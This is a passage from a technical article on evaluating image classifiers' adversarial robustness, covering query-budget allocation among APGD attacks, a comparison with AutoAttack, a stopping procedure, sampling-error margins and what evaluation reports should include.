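| APGD-min, cross-entropy | Ordinary | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | Restarts | 100 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | Targeted | – | – | 100 |
| APGD-min, DLR | Ordinary | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| APGD-min, DLR | Restarts | 1,700 | 3,500 | 3,600 |

With a budget of 12,000 queries, restarts receive 2,700 + 2,400 + 3,600 = 8,700, or 72.5%, compared with 45% when the budget is 4,000. The ordinary APGD-min runs stay at 700 queries throughout, which suggests that after about 700 queries a new start is more useful than extra steps.

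The best division of the budget depends on the norm. Under l1, restarts receive 9,300 of the 12,000 queries and targeted runs receive none. Under l2, targeted runs receive 4,700 and restarts 4,000. The three-quarters share for restarts under l∞ is therefore not a general rule.

Building the allocation also takes far more computation than using it. If each of the four l∞ attacks makes one ordinary run, five restarts and nine targeted runs, with 1,000 queries per run, the total is 60,000 queries per image for every training model. The saving comes from reusing the allocation on new models. The average index on the 13 held-out models was within 0.4 points of the average on the training models, so the allocation transferred well to similar defences.

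### Comparison with AutoAttack

The table compares the 12,000-query pools with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's average index is calculated from its results on each model.

| Norm | Models on which the pool's index matched or beat AutoAttack's | Average index, pool | Average index, AutoAttack | Models on which the pool matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
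| l1 | 13 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 13 |
| l∞ | 10 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 5 |

Under l∞, the pool did better on most models over the whole curve but not at the usual ε. Scionis and colleagues built their pools to lower the whole curve, while AutoAttack attacks one budget at a time.

The index comparison is also approximate, because AutoAttack does not measure distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look slightly weaker. This could matter under l∞, where the averages differ by only about 0.3 points. The larger l2 difference is more convincing and agrees with the results at the usual ε.

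One run of the minimum-norm pool gives a tester the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a new evaluation for each budget. The defence that looks best can change with the budget. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking as ε varied. Some movement is unavoidable, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model. More queries can only lower its curve, so it would also lose at 12,000. This doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve too.

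### Why the frontier can miss the worst case

The frontier includes only the results that known attacks found. In the four-image example, a pool of A and B matches the frontier exactly, so its index is 1. If a new attack reduced the distance for image 4 from 8 to 4, the frontier would reach zero at ε₀ = 5, and the index of the same pool would fall to (5 − 3.75)/(5 − 3.5), or 0.83. The gap already existed, but nobody could have measured it before the new attack.

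Attacks that share a weakness can give similar results that are all wrong. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool follows gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool does not faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. On such a model, the pool could have an index near 100% while most of the surviving images have adversarial examples nearby. A high index therefore means that giving these attacks more queries would add little, but it is much weaker evidence that no other attack would succeed.

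The conference version, *AttackBench* (2025), recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. Black-box attacks are easy to add to the pool because the frontier requires only a distance for each image. Attacks adapted to the defence matter even more, because no allocation learned from earlier models can account for them.

### A stopping procedure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an attacker who can compute 100 steps can almost always compute 1,000. The tester should therefore decide when to stop by looking at what the latest queries achieved, not by picking a round number of steps. The following procedure combines the paper's advice with the idea of gain per query:

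1. Fix the feasible set, the test images and a tolerance, which is the smallest drop in robust accuracy that would matter.
2. Run a varied pool that includes a gradient-free attack, and save the best point for each image.
3. On the surviving images, double the number of steps.
4. Add restarts, with at least ten starting points in total.
5. Add target classes and any useful loss that the pool lacks.
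6. Add an attack that works differently from the others, or one adapted to the defence.
7. Count the images that lines 3 to 6 broke. If they reach the tolerance, do another round, giving the most queries to whatever gained most per query.
8. If they fall short of the tolerance, repeat the diagnostic checks. Repair any fault and return to line 2, or stop if the checks find none.

For example, suppose 524 of 1,000 test images survive the first pool, and the tolerance is five images, or 0.5 points:

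| Addition | Images broken in round 1 | Images broken in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | 3 | 0 |
| More restarts | 9 | 2 |
| More targets and losses | 8 | 1 |
| A different attack | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |
| Robust accuracy afterwards | 50.4% | 50.0% |

The tester continues after the first round and moves on to the diagnostic checks after the second. Applying the tolerance to each added attack separately would be a mistake, since an attack may gain nothing just because it resembles one already in the pool.

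The tolerance should depend on the decision. Comparing defences one point apart requires a tolerance well below one point, but a rough ranking may need much less searching. In a check on 20 models, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* found a rank correlation above 0.97 between results from one restart and results from five.

Small gains can still be misleading, because an attack can make almost no progress for a long time before it breaks many images. Doubling the search would have shown that the tabular network looked robust only because MOEVA stopped too early, but an even slower attack could gain little from doubling and still succeed later. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions cases in which gradient attacks needed a million steps.

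### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the images that a model might face. If n images are a random sample and a share p of them survive, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 images and 50% robust accuracy, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin is 3.1 percentage points. The same attack on all such images would therefore probably give a robust accuracy between 46.9% and 53.1%. Samples of about this size are common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. At 50% robust accuracy, the margin depends on the number of images as follows:

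| Test images | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

This margin does not cover adversarial examples that the attack missed. Missed examples can only make the model look more robust than it is, and adding images does not reduce this error.

Comparing two models on the same images can be more precise than using a separate sample for each. Suppose 60 of 1,000 images survive only on model A and 40 survive only on model B, so A is ahead by two points. Images that survive on both models or neither do not affect this difference, which has a margin of error of about 2.0 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each model and robust accuracy near 50%, the margin would have been about 4.4 points. When two attacks run on the same model and images, their results on those images need no margin of error, though a small difference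 may not hold for other images.

### What to report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks for released code, a trained model and full attack settings. Together with the accounting problems above, this suggests that a report should state:

- the norm, ε, the pixel scale, the valid range and what the attacker knows about the defence;
- the exact model tested, its clean accuracy and any randomness it uses;
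- how many images the tester used and how they were chosen, with a list or hashes so that others can use the same ones;
- each attack's library and version, loss, step sizes, steps, starts, targets and EOT samples, and how the tester chose them;
- the maximum and average queries per image, with forward and backward passes listed separately, and any computation spent on tuning;
- the share of images that survived every attack;
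- robust accuracy over a range of budgets, extending far enough for the attack to succeed on every image;
- the tolerance and the gains from the last round of searching;
- the results of the diagnostic checks and of attacks adapted to the defence;
- the margin of sampling error;
- the saved adversarial images, so that others can check the budget and the model's predictions.

If the report compares the model with earlier defences, it should give their accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a defence's original paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the report should give 80%.
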